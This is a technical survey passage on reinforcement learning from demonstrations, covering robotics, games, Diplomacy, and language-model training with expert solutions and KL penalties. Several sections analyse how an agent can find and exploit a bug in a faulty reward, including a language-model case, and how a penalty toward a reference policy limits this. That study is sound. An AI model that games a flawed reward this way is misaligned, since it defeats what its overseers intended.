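Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations*, used this approach to train a simulated five-fingered hand with 24 degrees of freedom. The hand had to carry a ball to a target, turn a pen to a given orientation, unlatch and open a door, and drive a nail into a board with a hammer. They collected 25 successful demonstrations for each task. A person wearing a motion-capture glove and a virtual-reality headset performed three of the tasks. The pen was too hard to handle without a sense of touch,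 so its demonstrations came from a policy that had trained for a long time on a carefully designed reward. On that task, demonstrations reduced the training needed in the second round, but someone still had to design a reward. The researchers also added small random movements to the joints during recording, so that the data covered states slightly off the demonstrator's path.

Their method, DAPG (demonstration-augmented policy gradient), first clones the demonstrations and then continues with the augmented gradient. Reinforcement learning without demonstrations could also solve the tasks, but it required hand-tuned rewards and far too much practice for a physical robot, and it produced odd, brittle strategies. With demonstrations, the hand learned in the equivalent of a few hours of robot time. Its movements looked more natural and it coped better with changes in the environment, which Rajeswaran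 and colleagues attribute to human habits that steer learning towards robust strategies. DAPG also clearly outperformed the replay method of Vecerik and colleagues. *Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a follow-up, used DAPG to speed up learning on physical hardware.

It is less clear how much of this comes from the added term rather than the cloned starting policy. *Dexterous Imitation Made Easy* (2022) compared DAPG with plain reinforcement learning that starts from a cloned policy, and both reached high success rates on all its tasks. The term's weight also shrinks at the same rate whether the agent has overtaken the demonstrator or still needs help.

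### Imitating only where the critic agrees

Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017), in *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, let the agent's own value estimates decide when to imitate. They started from DDPG, the actor-critic algorithm that Vecerik and colleagues had also used. Their cloning loss is the squared distance between the actor's action and the demonstrated one, counted only where the critic's estimate for the demonstrated action is higher:

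$$L_{BC} = \sum_{i} \|\pi(s_i) - a_i\|^2 \; \mathbb{1}\left[Q(s_i,a_i) > Q(s_i,\pi(s_i))\right]$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition in brackets, called the Q-filter, holds and 0 otherwise. If the critic is accurate and the agent already acts optimally, no demonstrated action can have a higher value than the agent's own, so the loss is zero and the optimal policy stays the same. An inaccurate critic can make the filter discard a good demonstrated action by overrating the agent's action, or make the agent copy a bad one by overrating the demonstrator's. The critic's estimates are usually least accurate early in training, when the agent needs the demonstrations most.

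The experiments used a simulated robot arm that had to move objects to target positions. The reward was 0 when an object was within 5 cm of its target and −1 otherwise. For each task, a person recorded 100 demonstrations in virtual reality. Each update used 1,024 of the agent's transitions and 128 demonstrated ones. The method also used hindsight experience replay (HER), which stores each attempt a second time as if the place where the object ended up had been the goal. This turns failures, including the demonstrator's, into usable examples. In the task of sliding a puck to a target beyond the arm's reach, only 7 of the 100 demonstrations succeeded.

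The method learned block pushing four times as fast as HER alone, and puck sliding twice as fast. HER alone never learned to lift a block to a target in the air, because random movements almost never grasp it. With demonstrations, the agent learned to do this and also to stack several blocks, which neither reinforcement learning nor cloning managed by itself. Two years later, *Curiosity-Driven Multi-Criteria Hindsight Experience Replay* (2019) solved a similar set of stacking tasks without demonstrations, so demonstrations were helpful but not essential, as with the Atari games.

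### When the demonstrations are poor

The filter should matter most when demonstrations are bad, but it performed poorly in a recent test of this. Sun, Van and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Human-In-The-Loop Demonstrations in Reinforcement Learning for Digital Twin-Driven Robot Flexibility*, trained a simulated robot arm to reach a cube without hitting an obstacle. They then enlarged the obstacle so that the trained policy failed, and retrained the policy for 150,000 steps with demonstrations of varying quality. They used soft actor-critic (SAC) as the base algorithm, which resembles DDPG but uses a random policy and adds a bonus for keeping it random.

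They compared a cloning term in the actor's loss, the same term with the Q-filter, and a new arrangement that uses a separate cloned policy and has no imitation term in the agent's own policy. To compute its target in the new arrangement, the critic estimates the value of the next action under each policy, then weights the higher estimate by 0.8 and the lower by 0.2. Demonstrations therefore affect the agent only through the critic. The table gives success rates at the end of training, averaged over six runs, with a range where two versions of the new arrangement differed.

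| Demonstrations | Cloning term | With Q-filter | Separate clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-optimal | 97.5% | 94.0% | 96.3–97.7% |
| One poor attempt, stored ten times | 7.3% | 3.5% | 80.5–85.0% |
| Human, reaching the cube | 31.7% | 36.8% | 99.0–99.5% |
| Human, stopping short of the cube | 8.0% | 0.3% | 76.2–82.3% |

SAC reached 93.8% without any demonstrations, so poor demonstrations were worse than none for every method. The separate clone mainly reduced the harm they did. It had a visible advantage only with the complete human demonstrations, and the operator needed 230 attempts to record ten acceptable ones.

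Imitation terms can succeed even on poor data. When Sun and colleagues replaced the obstacle with a tall box, the order reversed. The plain cloning term succeeded in all test episodes, even with demonstrations that stopped 29 cm short of the goal. The separate clone averaged 17% with complete demonstrations, as did SAC without any demonstrations. The comparison also differed from the method of Nair and colleagues, since half of each training batch came from demonstrations, against a ninth in the original, whereas the separate-clone agent trained its critic only on its own experience. With the incomplete human demonstrations, the weight on randomness grew by a factor of a thousand or more in 10 of the 12 runs with a cloning term, so some of the failures look more like numerical instability than faithful copying. Still, the filter offered no reliable protection here, and there seems little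 reason to expect it to when the critic is training on the poor data.

### Starting near the end of a recording

Demonstrations can make rewards easier to find even if the agent doesn't imitate them. If the agent trains in a simulator, we can place it in a state that the demonstrator reached and let it continue from there.

In the ten-choice task, we first start the agent after the ninth choice in the correct recording. It has one choice left and finds the reward within four tries. We then start it after the eighth choice. It has already learned the tenth, so it needs at most four more tries to find the ninth. Working backwards this way, it learns the whole task in at most 40 tries, instead of about a million. The tries get longer as the starting point moves back, so the total number of choices is at most $4 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 10) = 220$. In general, this total grows with the square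 of the task's length, whereas the total for blind search grows exponentially.

Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, found the same change from exponential to quadratic growth in a simple model of tasks with rare rewards. They trained an agent on Montezuma's Revenge from one recording, starting every episode in a recorded state and using an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm with no imitation term. The agent they present scored 74,500, higher than any previously published result and more than twice the score of the best human game that DQfD had learned from.

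Starting states can also be drawn uniformly from the recordings instead of in strict backward order. *Boosting Reinforcement Learning and Planning with Demonstrations* lists several methods that do this, and it is also common when agents learn to imitate movements such as backflips. Nair and colleagues did it in some of their training episodes and used the final state of the recording as the goal. They also cite an earlier result with HER, in which lifting a block became the easiest of the three tasks when half of the practice attempts began with the block already in the gripper. An engineer can guess a helpful starting state for that task, but for stacking several blocks it is much simpler to take one from a recording.

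Changing where episodes start doesn't change the reward, so the best action in each state stays the same. But networks best fit the states that appear most often in training, so training should still end with episodes that begin at the real starting point.

A flawed recording can slow learning a lot, but it doesn't distort the objective. If the mistake is at the tenth choice, the agent loses nothing, since it can start after the ninth. If the mistake is at the fifth, every later state in the recording is a dead end. The last useful start is then after the fourth choice, from which random play succeeds once in $4^6 = 4{,}096$ tries. If the mistake is at the first choice, the recorded states don't help.

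Starting states also affect how likely an agent is to find an exploit in a faulty reward. Suppose again that a bug gives a reward of 2 for taking the fourth action ten times in a row, and that the recording begins with a different action. The agent can then reach the exploit only from the beginning of the task. By the time its starting point has moved back that far, it already gets a reward of 1 on most attempts and has little reason to try anything else. The exploit is still the best policy under the training objective, but the agent is much less likely to find it.

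### If the system cannot be reset

A simulator can load any state, but Duan, Qiu and colleagues (2026) object in *Learning from Demonstrations via Capability-Aware Goal Sampling* that nobody can put a physical robot back into the middle of a movement with the right joint velocities and angular momentum.

*Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses a second policy to reach useful starting states, so the environment doesn't have to be reset to them. This guide policy, which can be a clone of the demonstrations, controls the first $H$ steps of each episode, and the learning policy controls the rest. As the learner improves, $H$ shrinks until the learner acts alone. *Rocket Landing Control with Random Annealing Jump Start Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the effect as a change in the distribution of starting states. The theory in the 2022 paper assumes that the guide visits the states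 a good policy would visit, but not that it takes the right actions in them. Under that assumption, the amount of practice needed grows only polynomially with episode length, even if the learner explores just by taking occasional random actions.

The guide has to reach the starting state through its own actions, so the compounding errors of behaviour cloning return. If a clone with a 5% error rate makes the first nine of the ten choices, over a third of the learner's early attempts start from a hopeless position, which is tolerable. In a task with 100 choices, nearly all of them would.

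Duan and colleagues instead treat recorded states as goals that the agent must reach by itself. Their method, Cago, counts how often the agent has come close to each state in a recording. It finds the latest state that the agent reaches regularly and picks a goal from that part of the recording, so the goals move towards the end as the agent improves. Once the agent reaches the goal or runs out of time, a cloned policy takes over and explores from there. The agent also learns a model of the environment and trains mostly on attempts simulated with that model.

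Duan and colleagues tested Cago on eleven simulated manipulation tasks with rare rewards, including the door, hammer and pen tasks from Rajeswaran and colleagues, with 10 or 20 demonstrations per task. Cago beat the competing methods on the five hardest tasks of one benchmark and was the only method with high success rates on another. On the hand tasks, MoDem, which starts from a cloned policy and trains heavily on the demonstrations, learned faster than Cago at first but ended up performing worse. Cago's performance dropped sharply when the agent always aimed for the final state, or when the goals advanced on a fixed schedule that ignored what the agent could do. The comparison with jump-starting is less informative because Duan and colleagues could not train a reliable guide from so few demonstrations and replayed the recorded actions instead.

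Cago still resets the environment to the first state of a recording, which is easier than recreating a state in mid-movement but still requires someone to put the objects back. It also relies more on the demonstrations than the other start-state methods do. The policy's training reward is the negative of the estimated number of steps to the goal, so a recording that ends in the wrong place trains the agent to go to the wrong place. Detours in a recording do less harm because shorter routes get a higher reward.

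### An expert that gives up control

If a working but imperfect controller is available during training, somebody still has to decide when it should stop helping. Affinita, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Expert Guidance for Efficient On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, make this decision part of the optimization. They divide each episode into blocks of 100 steps. At the start of each block, a random draw gives control to the expert with probability $\lambda$ and to the learner otherwise. Because the draw ignores the state, expert and learner start their blocks from the same mix of situations, and their results are comparable. The expected return $J$ changes with the expert's share according to

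$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \lambda} = \sum_{j} \Gamma^{j}\, \mathbb{E}\left[a_E(s_j) - a_L(s_j)\right]$$

where $a_E$ and $a_L$ are the expected advantages of an expert block and a learner block that begin in state $s_j$, and $\Gamma$ is the discount factor per block. The share rises while the expert's blocks earn more and falls once the learner's do. If the two are equally good, this difference is zero and the expert would simply stay, so the method also charges a small price for using it. During expert blocks, the learner trains to imitate the expert's actions. When the share reaches zero, the imitation term disappears with it, and what remains is ordinary reinforcement learning with its original best policy.

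The experiments covered 25 continuous control tasks and 9 grid worlds with rare rewards. The experts typically reached 60 to 70% of the best return. On the control tasks, the method needed a median of 4.8 million steps to reach a good score, compared with 5.6 million for a jump-start method adapted to the same learner and 10.1 million for unguided PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm. In the grid worlds, cloning followed by PPO reached a good score faster than the method did, but it collapsed on some of the largest maps.

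A harder test, steering across a slippery frozen lake full of holes, used an expert that always failed. The expert planned the shortest route as if the ice weren't slippery, so it fell in before reaching the goal. The learner kept the general route but stayed farther from the holes, and it reached the goal in 98.5% of episodes. The jump-start method managed 28%, and PPO alone never left the starting area. On another task, when the researchers gave the expert an increasingly inaccurate model of the physics, the method stopped using the expert sooner, after 2.2 million steps with the least accurate model compared with 9.8 million with an exact one.

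Without the penalty for using the expert, the expert kept some control on 13 of the 25 control tasks even when the learner had caught up, and performance stalled at the expert's level. The imitation term needed more careful tuning. Removing it left the agent unable to learn the humanoid tasks, but a weight ten times the recommended one held the learner too close to the expert. The method also requires an expert that can respond in any state the learner reaches, so a set of recordings is not enough.

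### Which use of demonstrations carries the gain

These methods are not mutually exclusive, and most papers compare a complete system with a few rivals, so it is hard to tell which parts do the work. Bhatt, Chou and Atanasov (2026), in *Rainbow-DemoRL*, combined them systematically, with SAC as the base algorithm. They sorted the methods by what the agent takes from the demonstrations:

| What the agent uses | Variants tested | Fastest on its own |
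|---|---|---|
| The recorded data | Half of each batch from demonstrations; a cloning term in the actor's loss; both | Half-and-half batches |
| Networks trained beforehand | A cloned policy; a critic fitted to recorded returns, with a cloned policy; a policy and critic from offline reinforcement learning | Offline reinforcement learning, closely followed by cloning |
| A fixed policy's suggested actions | Take whichever action has the higher estimated value; average the two; learn a correction to the suggestion | Learning a correction |

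The tasks were picking up, pushing and stacking cubes with each of two simulated robot arms. The researchers excluded stacking with one arm because plain SAC, which uses no demonstrations, could not learn it within a million steps. That left five settings. They scored each method by the area under its success curve relative to plain SAC, so both fast learning and a high final success rate counted, and averaged three runs per setting.

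Using the data directly mattered most. Methods that kept training on the recordings all learned faster than those that only trained networks beforehand, and combinations without the recorded data brought only moderate gains. Half-and-half batches with a cloned starting policy and an untrained critic worked best overall, and this was also one of the simplest combinations. Half-and-half batches with a cloning term came close behind. Offline reinforcement learning did well on its own, but its critics start with deliberately low value estimates to avoid overrating untried actions. The agent then has to correct these estimates during practice, which often cancels the head start.

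The ranking changed somewhat on harder tasks, where the advantage of half-and-half batches shrank and the cloning term and some of the offline methods became more useful. The lack of a task that SAC cannot learn alone is therefore a limitation, because an imitation term might have helped most there.

The demonstrations were also unusually good and plentiful. Each task had 5,000 to 10,000 of them, all from a trained agent and filtered to at least 90% of its best return, and the reward tracked progress throughout each task. Rajeswaran and colleagues had 25 demonstrations per task, while Nair and colleagues had 100 and a reward given only at the goal. The study is good evidence for starting with the simple recipe when data is abundant and the reward is informative, but it doesn't test the recipe on a few dozen uneven human demonstrations.

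### Expert solutions in language-model training

Language models trained on problems with checkable answers have the same problem as the ten-choice agent. A common algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), samples several answers to each prompt. It computes each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If all the answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

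*Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (2025) introduced LUFFY, which adds solutions from a stronger model, such as DeepSeek-R1, to the group. If a group contains seven wrong answers from the model being trained and one correct expert solution, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. The expert solution then has an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong answer has −0.38, so the update now moves the model towards the expert's text.

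This pull weakens as the model improves, without a schedule. The expert solution's advantage falls to 0.38 when six of the model's seven answers are right, and to zero when all seven are right. The reward also keeps the model from imitating wrong expert solutions, which get a negative advantage if any of the model's answers are right and zero advantage if all of them are wrong. But an expert solution that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning still passes if the checker tests only the answer.

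When a model learns from another model's text, policy-gradient methods normally correct for the difference by dividing the learner's probability for each token (a word or part of a word) by the probability under the model that wrote it. LUFFY leaves out the expert's probabilities, partly because the two models may split text into tokens differently. Each token's weight in the update is then proportional to $u$, the learner's probability for it. A token with a probability of 0.9 gets 90 times the weight of one with a probability of 0.01, even though the unlikely token may be the reasoning step the learner was missing.

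LUFFY therefore reweights the probabilities. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) gives the function as

$$f(u) = \frac{u}{u + \kappa}, \qquad \kappa = 0.1$$

The push on a token's log-probability is now proportional to $u f'(u) = \kappa u/(u+\kappa)^2$, where $u$ is the token's probability. With $\kappa = 0.1$, the push is nearly the same for a token with a probability of 0.9 (0.09) as for one with a probability of 0.01 (0.083). It peaks at 0.25 for tokens with a probability of 0.1 and approaches zero for extremely unlikely ones, whereas ordinary cloning would push on every token equally. The survey credits the function with preventing the model's outputs from losing their variety too early. However, the correction is a heuristic, because without the expert's probabilities the update is no longer an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the expected reward.

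LUFFY also uses expert solutions whether or not the model needs them, and Affinita and colleagues criticize this fixed ratio of expert to learner samples. In its comparison with LUFFY, *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) used one expert solution and seven of the model's own answers for each prompt. The paper's own method conditions the model on the opening of a solution from another source and trains it from there. This is a start-state method, but the objection about resets doesn't apply because the state of a language model solving a written problem is just the text so far.

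*Learning Agentic Policy from Action Guidance* helps the model only on prompts where it fails completely. It studies models that answer questions by searching the web, with recorded lists of correct actions as demonstrations. The researchers first sampled 32 continuations from the model at each of various points in guided attempts. On hard questions, some continuations succeeded if they started past a particular point, but none did if they started earlier. More samples from the beginning would probably not have helped, because the model was stuck at a specific step.

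ActGuide-RL starts with a group of unaided attempts. If all of them fail, it puts the first few recorded actions into the prompt as a plan and searches for the smallest number of actions that produces a success. The model still writes the whole attempt itself, so the text is closer to its usual output than another model's solution would be. The update divides each token's probability without the plan by its probability with the plan, so that the model learns to act without it. Longer plans increased the mismatch between the two probabilities and made this correction noisier, which is the main argument for giving as little help as possible. The researchers left LUFFY's kind of reweighting out of their objective because they considered the remaining mismatch small enough.

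On GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require several steps of research, the scores were:

| Model | Before training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | ActGuide-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 9.7% | 11.7% | 18.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.3% | 11.7% | 25.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 15.5% | 25.2% | 35.9% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning halved the 7B model's score, so most of ActGuide-RL's apparent gain on that model comes from avoiding that loss. The percentages are out of 103 questions, so the guided 7B model answered only three more correctly than before training. The result for Qwen3-4B is stronger, and on another benchmark, WebWalkerQA, guidance raised that model's score by almost 28 percentage points over ordinary reinforcement learning. ActGuide-RL also performed about as well as the usual supervised training on complete demonstrations followed by reinforcement learning, but it needs only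 the actions, which are easier to record than the reasoning behind them.

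## Keeping a policy close to a model of the demonstrator

A margin loss or a cloning term acts only in states that the demonstrator visited, but a clone of the demonstrator outputs action probabilities in every state. If we freeze the clone as a reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and penalize the agent for departing from it, the demonstrations also affect the agent in states they don't contain. Their effect in those states depends heavily on what the clone predicts there.

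### The objective and its solution

The usual penalty is the KL divergence from the agent's policy to the reference policy, multiplied by a coefficient $\beta$. For a single choice with reward $r(a)$, the agent maximizes

$$J(\pi) = \sum_a \pi(a)\, r(a) - \beta \sum_a \pi(a) \ln \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}$$

To find the best policy, define

$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\, e^{r(a)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_b \pi_{\text{ref}}(b)\, e^{r(b)/\beta}$$

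Solving the first equation for the reward gives $r(a) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)} + \beta \ln Z$. If we put this into $J$, the reference probabilities cancel:

$$J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$, which multiplies each action's reference probability by $e^{r(a)/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning* (2023) calls a policy of this form a pseudo-posterior because the formula looks like Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior and the exponentiated return as the likelihood.

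Suppose the reference policy takes a mediocre action with probability 0.7, a better one with probability 0.299, and one that exploits a bug in the reward with probability 0.001, and that their rewards are 1, 2 and 10. At $\beta = 1$, multiplying each probability by the exponential of the reward gives $0.7e^1 \approx 1.90$, $0.299e^2 \approx 2.21$ and $0.001e^{10} \approx 22.03$. These sum to 26.14, so the exploit gets 84% of the probability after normalization.

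| Action | Reference | Reward | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 2$ | $\beta = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediocre | 70% | 1 | 7.3% | 54.6% | 64.0% |
| Better | 29.9% | 2 | 8.5% | 38.4% | 35.1% |
| Exploit | 0.1% | 10 | 84.3% | 7.0% | 0.9% |

The less often the reference policy takes an action, the larger the penalty for taking it. Always taking an action with reference probability $p$ incurs a penalty of $\beta \ln(1/p)$, which for the exploit is 6.9 at $\beta = 1$ and 27.6 at $\beta = 4$. A reward of 10 exceeds the first penalty but not the second.

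Raising $\beta$ to 4 also suppresses useful learning. The policy takes the better action 35% of the time, hardly more than the 30% before training. Tuning $\beta$ raises this to at most about 38%, near $\beta = 2$, where the policy still takes the exploit 7% of the time. The right $\beta$ also depends on the exploit's reward. If that reward were 30 instead of 10, the policy would take the exploit 57% of the time at $\beta = 4$. Anyone who tunes $\beta$ before the exploit has turned up has to guess the exploit's reward.

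Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, had this problem when training a language model. Once the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, the fixed penalty became too small to matter, and when they raised it enough to prevent this, the agent never began to improve. They switched to a budget, which allows any policy whose divergence from the reference stays below a limit. In the example, a budget of 0.1 keeps the exploit's probability below 4%, however high its reward. The same budget would let the agent raise the better action's probability from 30% to 51%, because shifting probability between common actions adds little divergence.

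A fixed $\beta$ changes which policy is best even if the reward is correct. Suppose the clone makes nine choices in the ten-choice task correctly, but at the remaining one takes a wrong action 99% of the time and the right one 1% of the time. At $\beta = 0.1$ the best policy makes this mistake in about 0.4% of attempts, but at $\beta = 0.5$ in 93%. If the clone gave the right action zero probability, the best policy would never take it, whatever the reward, because the formula would multiply the reward term by zero. Lowering $\beta$ towards zero during training, as Rajeswaran and colleagues did with their cloning weight, restores the original best policy, including any exploit.

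When actions have later consequences, the same formula applies in each state with $Q(s,a)$ in place of $r(a)$, provided that $Q$ also subtracts the penalties incurred at later steps.

### Human data as a start or as an anchor

AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves, but no penalty kept it close to them afterwards. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, presented in 2017, used no human games. It started from random play, and after three days of playing against itself it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days it was stronger than every earlier version, so human moves had evidently been useful but not necessary in Go.

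DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the Grandmaster level in the video game StarCraft II in 2019. Its training began with a policy cloned from human replays and kept a KL penalty towards that policy throughout. According to *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021), the penalty was meant to help exploration and preserve a variety of strategies. AlphaStar also received extra rewards for following human build orders, the sequences in which players construct buildings and units. When DeepMind trained versions with less human data, it found the data critical to good performance.

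In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) used far more human data to train an agent for Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and craft them into tools. The agent used a mouse and keyboard at 20 actions per second, so it had almost no chance of discovering anything by accident. Collecting one log from a tree takes 60 attack actions in a row, and a policy that attacks at random half the time would succeed once in $2^{60}$ tries.

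Online videos show what players did but not which keys they pressed. Baker and colleagues therefore hired people to play while software recorded their inputs, and trained a network on 1,962 hours of this play to infer each input from the frames before and after it. The network identified 90.6% of key presses correctly. They used it to label about 70,000 hours of online video, then trained an agent to imitate the players in those videos. The agent could chop down trees and turn the logs into planks, but it made only 0.19 crafting tables per hour, compared with 5.44 for the hired players. After reinforcement learning, it could craft diamond tools, which typically take a skilled player more than 20 minutes.

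In this case, the KL penalty towards the frozen clone mainly protects skills that don't yet earn reward. Players must smelt iron before they can make diamond tools, and the clone was trained on demonstrations of smelting but rarely gets far enough to do it. Training on the earlier steps could overwrite that skill before the agent has a use for it, and the penalty makes this less likely.

### Why self-play fails with human partners

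A Go program can win without playing like a person. Go is a two-player zero-sum game, meaning one player's gain is the other's loss. Such games have a minimax equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by switching alone. In a balanced game, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy doesn't lose on average, whatever the opponent does. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) points out that sound self-play algorithms converge to such an equilibrium, so with enough computing power they can in principle solve any finite two-player zero-sum game.

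This guarantee doesn't hold in cooperative games. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road. Each swerves to their own left or right, and they pass safely if they choose the same side. "Always left" and "always right" are both equilibria, and self-play can settle on either. An agent that has settled on left will always pass a copy of itself safely, but it will crash into any person who keeps right. More self-play won't correct this, because the agent already gets a perfect score against itself.

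Suppose that people keep right 90% of the time, a safe pass has a reward of 1, and both agents train with a KL penalty towards a clone of human drivers. At $\beta = 1$, the only stable outcome is for both to keep right about 96% of the time. At $\beta = 0.1$, both keeping left is also stable, because the reward for matching a partner who keeps left exceeds the penalty for departing from the clone. A weak penalty therefore does not guarantee the human convention. An agent can avoid this problem by training with partners whose strong penalty makes them behave like people, while using a weak penalty for its own choices.

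Jacob and colleagues first tested in chess and Go whether search with a human anchor produces human-like play. They used Monte Carlo tree search, which looks ahead through possible moves, using a network's move probabilities to decide which to examine. Earlier work had shown that this search approximately maximizes value minus a penalty for departing from those probabilities, although the penalty uses the KL divergence in the opposite direction. In chess, the network was Maia, a clone trained on about 10 million online games between players of similar strength.

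The version for players rated 1900 to 1999 predicted 53.2% of their moves correctly by itself and 54.3% with search. In Go, accuracy on professional games rose from 57.8% to 58.5%. These gains are small, but the standard error was only about 0.1 percentage points. Playing strength improved much more, and some settings won more than 90% of games against the clone while still predicting human moves better than it did. A likely explanation is that strong players plan ahead, which a network without search can only partly reproduce. When the anchor was too weak, accuracy fell below the clone's.

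### Diplomacy with people

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. They write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. Players usually need to cooperate to advance, by supporting each other's units, but only one can win outright. In the no-press version, players cannot talk and have to signal their intentions through their moves. When a game ends without an outright winner, each player's score is the square of their number of centres divided by the sum of all players' squares. Seven equally good players would average 14.3% each.

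Jacob and colleagues built a planning program that looks one turn ahead and penalizes each player's divergence from a clone of human players. With a penalty weight of $\beta = 0.1$, it predicted human orders about as well as the clone did and scored 1.4 times as much. With $\beta = 0.001$, it scored higher than search without a penalty and predicted human orders more accurately. Its advantage in a mixed pool of programs was small (32.9% against 31.3%, each with a standard error of 0.7 points).

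Bakhtin and colleagues then added the penalty to self-play training. Their agent, Diplodocus, assumes a population of players with different values of $\beta$. Players with a high $\beta$ play much like the human clone, while those with a low $\beta$ mostly maximize their score. In the tournament, the agent planned with values from 0.0001 to 0.1 for this population but chose its own moves with 0.0001. As in the driving example, the partners are human-like and the agent is freer to respond to them. The agent used higher values on the first turn, which made its openings more varied and more human-like.

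The tournament had 200 games and 62 human participants, from beginners to experts. Each game had one program and six people, all anonymous. The organizers paid people by the hour rather than by result, to discourage collusion. Four programs played 50 games each:

| Program | Use of human data | Score against other programs | Score against people | Rank among 43 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Penalty throughout, $\beta$ of 0.01 and 0.1 in training | 28% | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
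| Diplodocus-Low | Penalty throughout, $\beta$ of 0.0001 and 0.1 in training | 29% | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
| BRBot | Learned the best response to human clones | 18% | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
| DORA | None | 13% | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

The ranking includes the programs and everyone who played at least five games, and it adjusts for the strength of opponents and starting positions. DORA shows the limits of self-play most clearly. It was superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy, but against six people it did no better than an average participant. Three expert players later reviewed the games without knowing which program was which. Each chose one of the Diplodocus agents as the strongest and one as the partner they would most like to have.

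BRBot shows why learning to beat a human clone is not quite enough. Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that such an agent adapts too closely to the clone, which blunders badly more often than people do. As they acknowledge, the tournament alone cannot establish that Diplodocus is better than BRBot, because their error margins overlap. The games between programs are stronger evidence, because the gap is at least ten percentage points, with standard errors of about one point.

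Bakhtin and colleagues also tested whether initializing an agent from human play could replace the penalty. An agent that started with networks trained on human games and then trained through ordinary self-play scored 15% against other programs, barely more than DORA. Its play drifted away from human play during training. A variant that froze the move-proposal network during self-play scored 20%, so reducing the drift helped even without the penalty.

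### Driving partners and learned skills

Driving also depends on conventions. *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (2024) applied human-regularized self-play to driving simulation, and *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) studied how much human data this requires. Thirty minutes of human recordings, 0.04% of the Waymo Open Motion Dataset's training set, markedly improved coordination when combined with about 60 years of simulated driving, roughly a million times as much experience. Without human regularization, agents could drive aggressively and thread through narrow gaps, whereas the regularized agent waited for others to pass.

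So little data could hardly teach the agent to drive from scratch, but it may be enough to select among ways of driving that self-play can find. The evidence comes from simulated human drivers, so it doesn't establish that real drivers would find the agent easy to deal with. The Diplomacy tournament was a stricter test because the other players were people.

For robots, a reference policy over individual motor commands can be too fine-grained. *Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Learned Skills* (2021) instead uses skills, reusable sequences of actions extracted from recorded behaviour. Its method, SkiLD, combines a large set of experience from other tasks with demonstrations of the new one. According to *Skill-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning Acceleration from Heterogeneous Demonstrations* (2024), SkiLD uses a model of the skills (a skill posterior) to regularize the policy while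 it learns the new task.

Choosing among skills can make exploration much easier. If the right sequence in the ten-choice task consisted of two five-choice skills from a library of eight, an agent that picked skills at random would succeed once in 64 tries instead of once in about a million. But if the library lacked either skill, the agent could not complete the task using only its skills.

### How much practice the penalty can save

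*Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) gives a guarantee for the simplest version of the method, which clones the demonstrator and then trains with a KL penalty towards the clone. Let $\varepsilon_D$ be how far the demonstrator's return falls short of the best possible return, and let $K$ be the divergence from demonstrator to clone, summed over an episode. Let $\varepsilon_T$ be how far training falls short of the best possible value of the penalized objective. The trained policy's return then satisfies

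$$V^* - V^{\pi} \le \varepsilon_D + \varepsilon_T + \beta K$$

The proof starts with the demonstrator's policy, which would score $V^* - \varepsilon_D - \beta K$ on the penalized objective. The trained policy scores at most $\varepsilon_T$ less than the best policy on that objective, so it scores at most $\varepsilon_T$ less than the demonstrator. Its actual return is at least as high as its penalized score, because the penalty is never negative. If $\varepsilon_D = 0.02$, $\varepsilon_T = 0.03$, $K = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the trained policy is within $0.02 + 0.03 + 0.05 = 0.1$ of the best return.

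With $N$ demonstrations, $K$ shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/N$. More demonstrations therefore allow a larger $\beta$ for the same loss of return. A larger $\beta$ in turn makes learning easier, because it curves the objective more sharply around its best policy. For a target precision $\varepsilon$, the paper bounds the number of practice episodes by a quantity proportional to

$$\frac{H^6 S^3 A^2}{N \varepsilon^2}$$

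up to logarithmic factors, where $H$ is the number of steps, $S$ the number of states and $A$ the number of actions. Without demonstrations, known bounds also grow as $1/\varepsilon^2$ but lack the division by $N$. Doubling the number of demonstrations thus halves the bound on practice.

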